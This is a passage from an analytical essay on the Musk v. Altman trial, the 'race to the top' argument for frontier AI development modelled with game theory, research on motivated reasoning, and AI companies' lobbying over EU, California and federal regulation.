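Brockman's journal was the most damaging exhibit. Roytburg, citing the judge's January 2026 order, reports that Brockman wrote in September 2017 that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Sherwood News dates the entry to August 2018, but Musk had left by then, so 2017 seems more likely. In Sherwood's longer extract, Brockman also asks whether Musk is the "glorious leader" he would pick.

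That September, then, Brockman had three reasons to refuse Musk: the danger of one person controlling AGI, his own freedom to choose, and money. We can't tell from the refusal which mattered most. The journal is also hard to reconcile with the "Honest Thoughts" email. According to the email, the prospect of equity had made Brockman and Sutskever too willing to accept Musk's control, whereas Brockman's journal has money as a reason not to accept it. His view of the deal may have changed as its terms did, or the email may have simplified his thinking.

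When Brockman testified in May 2026, his shares were worth almost $30 billion, according to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*. He said that in 2017 he had been deciding whether to accept Musk's terms or reject them and build a separate company. He described his thinking as "If I can reach a billion dollars, I feel I'm good," and said that beyond that he wouldn't have cared which path it was. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked several times why he hadn't given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman answered that he and his colleagues had built its value through "blood, sweat and tears" after Musk left, and the judge remarked that he hadn't really answered the question.

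Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman also admitted he had never paid the $100,000 he pledged to the nonprofit at its founding. The Information reported that Molo contrasted Brockman's wealth with OpenAI's founding papers, which said it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". In Brockman's defence, the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion by then, and a person can wonder about a billion dollars and still care about other things. But money was more than a passing thought, because by his own account in court a billion dollars would have settled the matter for him. Altman, by contrast, has repeatedly said that he owns no OpenAI equity, so personal shareholdings can't explain his part in the dispute.

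Musk and OpenAI each chose which extracts from Brockman's notes to publish. Musk's filing quoted his note of 6 November 2017 that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a b-corp three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer passages. According to OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever were deciding whether to accept Musk's demand for a commitment. They never accepted, because they thought it would be dishonest to do so and then convert. The longer text supports part of this, since Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed. But he also predicted that Musk would correctly say they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company without him.

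Musk's filing also quoted Musk himself selectively. It said he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic, but the notes of that call show he was discussing how to move from a nonprofit to a b-corp or an ordinary company. OpenAI's reply left out the question about $1 billion and a line written days after the November meeting, "It would be nice to be making the billions".

### What the court decided

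When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she called some of the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not enough to show that Musk would probably win, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. Just before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims, which left two of his original 26 claims: breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026).

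On 18 May 2026 nine jurors found unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Timely claims had to concern harm he suffered after cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Under the verdict form, jurors had to decide the time limit first and go no further if they found a claim late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose or whether its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. The jury's role was advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding two days later.

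The jurors heard weeks of evidence about motive, but their verdict didn't depend on it. Each side has since claimed more than the verdict established. Musk called the outcome a technicality and said nobody who followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves, and that only the timing was in dispute. OpenAI says the jury found against him "after carefully weighing all the evidence".

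Musk promised to appeal. Other claims in Musk v. Altman are unresolved, so he can't appeal until the whole case ends or the judge enters a separate final judgment on the part he lost. He asked for that judgment on 19 May. According to a Chinese-language legal update on Mondaq, written after 10 August 2026, the judge hadn't granted it and Musk hadn't filed a notice of appeal. The remaining claims mostly concern competition, including whether OpenAI and Microsoft unfairly shut out rivals. In July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, to mediate, according to MLex (2026).

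### Sincere belief, motivated reasoning or pretext?

Some of the founders' private messages about safety are tactical, as they would be if safety were a pretext. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". But his steps for keeping it included putting more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed elsewhere, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Someone using safety as a pretext would need to look careful, but would have less reason to propose more safety work in private.

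That email is weaker evidence because it was written to Musk, who was known to fear AI and who, by his own reckoning in Brockman's notes, had supplied 70 percent of the cash. A fundraiser with no fear of AI would still have written to him about safety. The journal wasn't written for Musk, and its published pages are mostly about money, Musk and the company's structure. They contain moral scruples, such as Brockman's remark that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", but little about the dangers of AI. That omission is also weak evidence, because lawyers picked those pages for a dispute about corporate structure.

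Musk's messages are better evidence of real fear, since he was the donor and had nobody to impress. He told Brockman in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, because its goal was for one mind to rule the world. Eighteen months later he asked for majority ownership of OpenAI. He probably did fear that one person would control AGI, but he still concluded that he should have control at first. Brockman and Sutskever also feared a dictatorship and preferred an arrangement in which they shared power, though they offered to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire. These fears repeatedly led people to conclusions that suited them, which fits motivated reasoning better than pure sincerity or pretence. The admission about financial return fits it best.

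We would learn more from an episode in which safety and money conflicted, but the papers contain only a hint of one. In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion by selling a cryptocurrency. Altman told Musk that some of the safety team had many concerns about unintended effects and that he wanted to consult everyone. The founders dropped the sale within weeks. But Musk had also refused to support it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, so we can't know whether the safety team's concerns alone would have stopped it.

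Brockman's notes record a question about Musk: if he really thought AGI would arrive first and change everything, why wouldn't he put his own fortune into it and give up on Mars? Molo asked Brockman much the same question about Brockman's own $29 billion. Neither man passed this test of belief, but it is a harsh one, because people can believe that something matters enormously and still keep most of their money.

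OpenAI also can't be treated as representative of the whole industry. Its papers are public because one founder fell out with the others, started a competitor and could afford to sue. They record the thoughts of a few people who ran a small nonprofit, not those of the roughly 4,000 people who now work there. DeepMind appears in them only as the rival to beat. The lawsuit produced no comparable emails from Hassabis, so nobody can check whether he intended anything like the dictatorship OpenAI's founders feared.

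## Is "better us than someone else" a good reason to build it?

Altman made the race argument in his 2015 email to Musk, but Anthropic has published the fullest version. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei explains how the bet is supposed to pay off. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

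1. Other people will build powerful AI whether or not a careful company does.
2. How dangerous it is depends on the choices of the people who build it.
3. The careful company would make safer choices than its rivals, and would keep making them under commercial pressure.
4. From the frontier, it can also make its rivals' AI safer, through research, example and influence on the law.
5. This does more good than the company does harm by speeding up the field.
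6. So the careful company should build powerful AI.

The argument depends heavily on the fifth premise. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 20 percent without the company, and its research and example cut that to 15 percent. If its presence also speeds up the field enough to raise the risk by a fifth, to 18 percent, the company has still made the world safer. If the speedup raises the risk by half, to 22.5 percent, the world would have been safer without the company. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

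Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. He says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His critics often attack a cruder version of the strategy. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who thinks Amodei believes human survival depends on his company building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do. He does say something close to this about authoritarian states, but his argument about other American companies doesn't require Anthropic to win.

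### When an employee makes the argument

An engineer who says "if I don't take the job, someone else will" makes a different assumption, that the company will fill the post with someone about as good. That is often true of a single vacancy. A founder can't use the same excuse, because a new company adds a competitor instead of filling an existing place.

Even for employees, the excuse is only partly true across a whole labour market. When someone refuses to work on AI, companies have to raise pay slightly to attract a replacement, and at the higher pay they hire slightly fewer people. Suppose a 1 percent rise in pay attracts *S* percent more workers and makes companies want *D* percent fewer. Each refusal then shrinks the workforce by

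*D / (S + D)*

of a worker. If *S* and *D* are equal, the field loses half a worker. If *S* is 3 and *D* is 1, it loses a quarter.

The excuse that someone else would build it anyway is weakest for the best-paid researchers. Meta would have no reason to offer someone $250 million if the next candidate were nearly as good. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher adds only the difference between their own work and that of the person the company would otherwise have hired.

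Some people would refuse the job even if they were fully replaceable. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and hears of a job researching them. If George turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought that looking only at outcomes ignores the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions. A researcher who agrees with him can turn down a job while accepting that doing so changes nothing.

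### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how teams that all want to avoid disaster might still neglect safety. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

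A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's ability, and let the leader be ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s − d*, which is worth about *s − d*. It accepts defeat as long as

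*s(1 − e) ≥ s − d*, which simplifies to *s ≤ d/e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, and safety can't exceed 1. It therefore chooses the smaller of 1 and *d/e*, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give. The table shows what happens when the lead is 0.2.

| Enmity (*e*) | *d/e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Value to follower of accepting defeat | Value to follower of overtaking |
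|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

When teams know each other's abilities, adding a team always raises the overall danger, because the gap between the top two teams tends to shrink. If abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the enmity between teams (*e*) is 0.5, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a 42 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 53 percent with three. But adding a team can lower the danger when each team knows only its own ability, provided ability matters much more than skimping on safety.

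All the teams in the model have the same values, while the race argument is about a company that is more careful than its rivals. But the derivation can be extended to such a company, because it depends only on the follower's enmity. The leader already wants as much safety as its lead allows, so wanting safety more doesn't help it.

Suppose a new company joins the race in the middle row of the table and lands 0.1 behind the leader. If its enmity is also 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If its enmity is 0.1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4, because the new company would rather accept a safe defeat than overtake the leader. If the new company takes the lead, its safety depends on the size of that lead. A lead of 0.3 over the old leader allows safety of 0.6, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2, however careful its founders are.

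A careful newcomer that doesn't mind who wins therefore does no harm in second place. OpenAI once promised to act this way. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the company's charter, which commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, although the charter lets OpenAI judge when the condition applies.

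The race argument can also make rivals more hostile to each other. A company that fears only its rivals' carelessness should welcome it when one of them builds AI safely. But a company that also fears what a rival would do with a working AI, as OpenAI's founders feared what Hassabis would do, has reason to cut its own precautions to keep the rival from getting there first.

The model leaves out most of what Amodei relies on. In it, precautions always slow a team down, teams can't copy each other's safety methods, and the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome. So it doesn't include the benefit of Anthropic publishing a technique that makes safety easier for everyone.

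### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

Even if someone will eventually build powerful AI, the date isn't fixed. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. By his own reasoning, a company that brings powerful AI forward by a year may do serious harm.

The reactions to that essay are evidence both for and against inevitability. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's proposal, while Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook". Altman said the need to pace AI had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. So the leaders of Anthropic's main American rivals said they would accept a slower race, but they risked little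 by saying so, and none of them had to slow down alone.

Felstead treats the race as a collective-action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each believes it gains by defecting. Fear of antitrust lawsuits may also deter companies from agreeing to pause, though governments can remove that obstacle by changing the law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. Anthropic also argued that one company slowing down alone would do little to reduce the risk, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm as Claude Team Warns Risks Could Spiral*.

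That argument treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge this assumption. They write mainly about states, but their reasoning also applies to companies. They start from the usual picture of a race between two rivals. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to a race.

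Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this picture understates the dangers of a race and overstates the power that winning would bring. They lower the payoff from a shared race to 1 and the payoff from racing alone to 3. But with these numbers, racing is still never worse than holding back if the rival's choice is fixed. Both options yield 3 if the rival holds back, and racing yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival races.

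Their case therefore depends on whether restraint makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability *p* if a company races and *q* if it holds back. Racing is worth 3 − 2*p* and holding back is worth 3 − 3*q*, so holding back is better if *q* is less than two-thirds of *p*. If *p* is 90 percent, *q* must be below 60 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the two-thirds threshold is only illustrative. They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race.

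The calculation helps explain why the inevitability premise was more plausible when Anthropic's founders first relied on it than it is now. In 2021, a few researchers could hardly have changed Google's plans by deciding not to found Anthropic. In 2026, Anthropic is one of the two leading companies, and its rivals watch what it does.

### Does one more company speed up the rest?

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Anthropic's founders had accelerated it before they started the company. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of them worked out in 2019 how predictably AI models improve with size and data, then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. They did this partly because they thought models that could read and write would be easier to teach about human values. People worried about safety were the first to make the 2019 discovery,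 though other researchers would probably have made it before long.

Anthropic tried to avoid this effect with its own first model. It trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, on the grounds that the gap between it and the best public models had shrunk. By waiting, Anthropic may have given up the position that ChatGPT won, but it didn't prevent the race. This supports its view that one company achieves little by holding back on its own.

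In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a second race, the "race to the top" on safety, and that this encourages rivals to join both. He thinks even Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low to make that a good trade, and adds that a company can run the race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees that the strategy works from behind but says it works better from the front, because the leader can do more to raise other companies' standards. That may be true, but the leader also puts the most pressure on rivals to catch up.

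At least one case suggests that Anthropic can influence competitors by example. In September 2026 it committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman soon made the same commitment for OpenAI. But in thezvi's view, neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

### Do careful companies stay careful?

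OpenAI was once the careful newcomer, but within six years some of its staff had left to found Anthropic. They told Vox that they wanted to build a safety-first company. So the race argument helped create two frontier companies, the second partly because its founders thought the first wasn't careful enough. OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt that founders' intentions are enough to keep a company careful, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic will follow the same path.

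In October 2026, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but delayed their general release until June while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The delay is evidence for the third premise, but because Amodei chose the nine examples himself, the list doesn't show how often Anthropic chose commercial gain over safety.

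The premise also requires a careful company to stop if it can no longer build AI safely. Amodei says Anthropic would, but thezvi sees no explanation of how it would know when to stop. Anthropic acknowledged part of this difficulty in 2023. It described a pessimistic scenario in which safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI, and warned that safety might look easy until very powerful systems existed. The evidence for stopping could therefore be late and ambiguous, and the people judging it would have a great deal to lose by stopping.

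In September 2026, the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone under Amodei's plan was admitting the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Amodei agreed with Jacob Coxon about the danger but made slowing down depend on other companies and governments. By November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had taken first steps of its own toward the rules he wanted for everyone.

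### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic's 2023 essay gives several reasons why safety researchers need the most capable models. The worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including one in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using written principles. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on large models.

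Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the need for experiments on frontier models. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, likewise says the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. Vox's reporter remarked that a company's claim to need billions of dollars for safety research could look self-serving.

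Researchers need access to frontier models, but they don't necessarily need to work for a company that sells those models. Anthropic argued in 2023 that using someone else's model over the internet isn't enough, because work on interpretability and training requires developing models in-house. That argument has since weakened, because anyone with the hardware can inspect and retrain open-weight models, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that many frontier models are open-weight. Embedded evaluators could also do some of this work if companies gave them the access that Amodei describes, though unlike Anthropic's own researchers, they would depend on a company's permission.

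In his case against slowing down in 2023, Amodei wrote that studying the alignment risks of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If so, studying those risks was a weak reason to be at the frontier at the time. He could reply that Anthropic had to build up its staff, methods and computing power then to study today's far more informative models. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that much of the safety benefit was promised for later years, while any acceleration began at once.

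Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that frontier models help safety research, but say that racing wastes much of the benefit. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if competition prevents a company from acting on a bad result. Anthropic's delay of Mythos suggests that the company can still act on a bad result, at least when that means waiting a few months.

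### What a financial stake does to honest judgement

Several of these premises depend on judgements that are hard to check, such as how careful a company will be in five years. Motivated reasoning can most easily influence judgements like these, and experimenters have measured it in other settings.

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, gave pairs of students the papers from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each student privately wrote down a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess, and then the pairs bargained for real money. Plaintiffs named fair settlements about $17,700 higher than defendants did, and their guesses of the judge's award were about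 $14,500 higher, even though an honest guess gave each student the best chance of the bonus.

A later experiment indicated that much of the bias came from reading the evidence after learning which side one was on. When students learned their roles before reading the papers, the two sides' guesses of the judge's award differed by about $18,600, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When students read the papers first, the guesses differed by only $6,900, and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle.

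Studies of doctors suggest that professional training doesn't remove this kind of bias. In a 2001 survey by Michael Steinman and colleagues, 61 percent of trainee doctors said that drug companies' promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent thought the same of other doctors. James Orlowski and Leon Wateska (1992) tracked the use of two drugs at a hospital after the manufacturers took some of its doctors to conferences at luxury resorts. Use of one drug more than tripled and use of the other more than doubled, although most of the doctors had said the trips wouldn't affect them. The study wasn't randomized, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

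The closest parallel to the race argument is an experiment by Sah and Loewenstein (2010), which tested how people respond to being given a justification. They asked about 300 trainee doctors whether accepting gifts from drug companies was acceptable. In the comparison group, 22 percent said it was, compared with 48 percent of doctors who had first answered questions about the sacrifices they made during training. The share rose to 60 percent when the survey also suggested that low pay and debt might justify the gifts. The race argument may affect AI researchers in a similar way, by giving them a respectable reason for something they already have cause to want.

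AI researchers have far more money at stake than these students and doctors. The Week reports that nearly all of Anthropic's employees are now millionaires. Anthropic describes commercial success as central to its mission, so its staff can justify almost any profitable decision on safety grounds. One former employee said many colleagues think it "responsible" for the company to gain more power.

But AI researchers aren't assigned to companies at random. Many chose Anthropic because they already believed the race argument, so their jobs can't have caused that belief. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before the company existed. Researchers also have years to think and plenty of critics to correct them, while the students had only an afternoon. The experiments make it likely that a financial stake shifts researchers' judgement, but they don't show by how much.

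They also don't show that the race argument is false. The judge in the Texas case awarded $30,560, and nobody could have worked out that figure from knowing which student wanted a high award. Anthropic's interests are a reason to give less weight to its assurances about its future conduct. But they have no bearing on whether rivals would slow down or whether safety research needs frontier models, and outsiders can investigate both questions.

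Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. Telling students about it didn't help, because they expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. The difference between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent. In 2023 Anthropic wrote of its forecast of rapid progress that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", which is a general warning like the one given to the students. Publishing a list of the findings that would make it stop building would be closer to listing the weaknesses of its own case.

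## Do the companies' calls for regulation serve their own interests?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked governments to regulate them. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation for their own benefit, often to keep out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and hadn't approved a new long-distance carrier since Congress created it in 1938. A rule like that brings a few firms enough profit to pay for lobbyists, while each of their millions of customers loses too little to organise against it.

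In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how rules that serve business interests win public support. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds to ban Sunday liquor sales. Bootleggers also wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support a law that enriched the bootleggers, and the two groups did not need to coordinate. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and large AI companies to the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that some companies share their fears, but argues that regulation hurts small firms whatever the motives behind it.

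The large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it reopened European markets to American meat. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* says that when Congress extended inspection in 1906, the packers fought mainly over who would pay and won, leaving taxpayers to pay the inspectors and smaller packers to meet the same requirements. Inspectors also kept diseased meat off the market, which shows that a rule can help large firms and the public at once.

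### When a company gains from a rule

A self-serving rule burdens a company's rivals more than the company itself. Suppose a law costs its sponsor *F* dollars a year. It also drives some rivals out of business, which brings the sponsor *S* dollars of extra sales at a profit margin of *m*. The sponsor comes out ahead if

*m × S > F*

Take a law that makes every AI developer pay for a $10 million audit each year. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue for three invented firms, with and without an exemption for firms earning under $500 million.

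| Yearly revenue | Audit cost if everyone pays | Audit cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |

If every firm must pay for an audit, the smallest may close. Suppose its customers move to the largest firm, which keeps 40 cents of every dollar as profit. The largest firm gains $20 million in profit, spends $10 million on its own audit and ends up $10 million better off. With the exemption, the smallest firm survives, and the largest pays $10 million without gaining those customers. The burden is then heaviest for the firm with $600 million in revenue, and a firm just under the exemption threshold has a reason not to grow past it.

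A company can also gain from a law that doesn't hurt its rivals, if the law prevents a stricter one. Suppose a company sees a 60 percent chance of a law that would cost it $100 million a year. A milder law that costs $30 million a year and rules out the strict one would save it an average of $30 million a year. So whether a proposal serves a company's interests depends partly on how its cost compares with the cost of what would probably happen without it.

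A company may sincerely support a rule that happens to help it, so its support is the strongest evidence of sincerity when the rule would hurt it more than its rivals.

### The European Union's AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Licensing is the kind of control over entry that Stigler described, although Altman also said he didn't want to slow down start-ups. A month later *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken the draft AI Act.

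In a seven-page paper sent to the officials in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, though people could put it to high-risk uses, according to eDiscovery Today (2023). Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that choose a high-risk use. Under that approach, a small firm that used GPT-3 to screen job applicants would have paid most of the compliance costs, and OpenAI much less. There is a reasonable case for this, because the small firm knows how it uses the model, but only OpenAI could examine how the model was trained.

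The next draft dropped language that would have treated general-purpose systems as high-risk. Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights said OpenAI "got what they asked for", International Business Times reported. OpenAI succeeded only in part, since the final act of 2024 imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the largest ones.

OpenAI's lobbying served its interests, but not in the way Stigler described. It wanted to shift costs to its customers, and a start-up building a rival model would have benefited in the same way. Altman's views could have changed in the eight months between the paper and his testimony. They probably hadn't changed much, because later that May he said OpenAI might have to leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the act, though he soon took the remark back.

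### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024, would have made developers take reasonable care that their models didn't cause a catastrophe. It would also have required them to be able to shut the models down and to file a statement of compliance, and the state could have sued developers that didn't comply, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so very few companies would have had direct compliance costs. Start-ups, venture capitalists and many large technology companies still opposed it.

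OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, while repeating its support for federal regulation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that one set of federal policies would serve innovation better than a patchwork of state laws, The Decoder reported. Wiener answered that Congress was unlikely to pass anything substantial soon. If he was right, relying on federal law, as OpenAI preferred, would have left AI companies without substantial new regulation for the time being.

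Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and got several of them. The amended version replaced criminal penalties for lying to the government with civil ones and dropped a proposed state regulator. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its harms, according to Fortune (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Anthropic was then far smaller than Google or Meta, so the bill's fixed costs would have taken a larger share of its revenue than of theirs. Its support for the bill is therefore evidence against Karpf's claim that Amodei has only ever sought regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. The evidence is modest because Anthropic's support was late and hesitant, and came after legislators had removed some of the provisions that would have hurt it.

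SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires less. Developers of highly capable models must publish safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic backed the bill before it passed, though it too would have preferred a federal law, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. OpenAI urged Newsom to avoid inconsistent state rules, arguing that they would slow down American companies and benefit Chinese companies, which would ignore them. It also argued that federal rules would be fairer to start-ups, although SB 53 already spared almost all of them.

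In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office described the bill as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. The bill therefore required little of Anthropic that it hadn't already promised to do. But the other three had made similar promises, so this can't explain why Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

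When David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of damaging start-ups, he was complaining about both SB 53 and state regulation in general. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that simple rules with thresholds protect start-ups, and SB 53 supports his claim. Sacks had a better case against state regulation in general. State legislators had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in a year, by the R Street Institute's count, and a small company can't easily follow them all.

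The New Republic compares AI companies to oil producers that endorsed a global carbon tax, which nobody had a practical way to introduce, while lobbying against specific climate laws. OpenAI's record up to 2025 fits the comparison well, because it asked for licensing in principle and then resisted the actual bills in the EU and California. Anthropic's record over the same period fits less well.

### Attempts to override state laws

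In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Later that year the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban would have saved every AI company money and left customers and bystanders to bear any harm that state laws might have prevented.

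Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, arguing that without a federal plan it would leave neither the states nor the nation able to act (Quartz, *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic had argued for keeping laws that it would have to obey and that its larger rivals could more easily afford to obey. But the vote makes that position look less brave in hindsight, and in 2026 Anthropic itself proposed overriding some state laws.

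### The federal proposals of 2026

Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted independent testers to check every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

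Such a law would fall mostly on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, all of which can afford an audit. It might hurt a company like Safe Superintelligence, which could exceed a compute threshold while still earning nothing. But Sacks himself says that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, and companies that far ahead have little to gain from bankrupting small start-ups. The R Street Institute sees more competition, with five or six companies taking turns in the lead and about ten close behind. Even the companies close behind have probably raised enough money to pay for testing. Open-weight models may be a greater threat to the leaders' profits, so a rule aimed at those models would be more suspicious.

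By then Anthropic's proposal was one of several. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House that summer, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz drafted their own bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four pending California bills, Malone News reported. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 two years earlier, so endorsing state bills was a real change. Lehane's statement also came in the week that Jacob Coxon's resignation made AI danger front-page news, when opposing all regulation would have harmed the company.

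### A slowdown or a cartel?

Three days after Lehane's essay, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted evaluators, common limits, diplomacy, and an antitrust waiver that would let competing companies discuss those limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to produce less, and a court might treat an agreement to slow research the same way.

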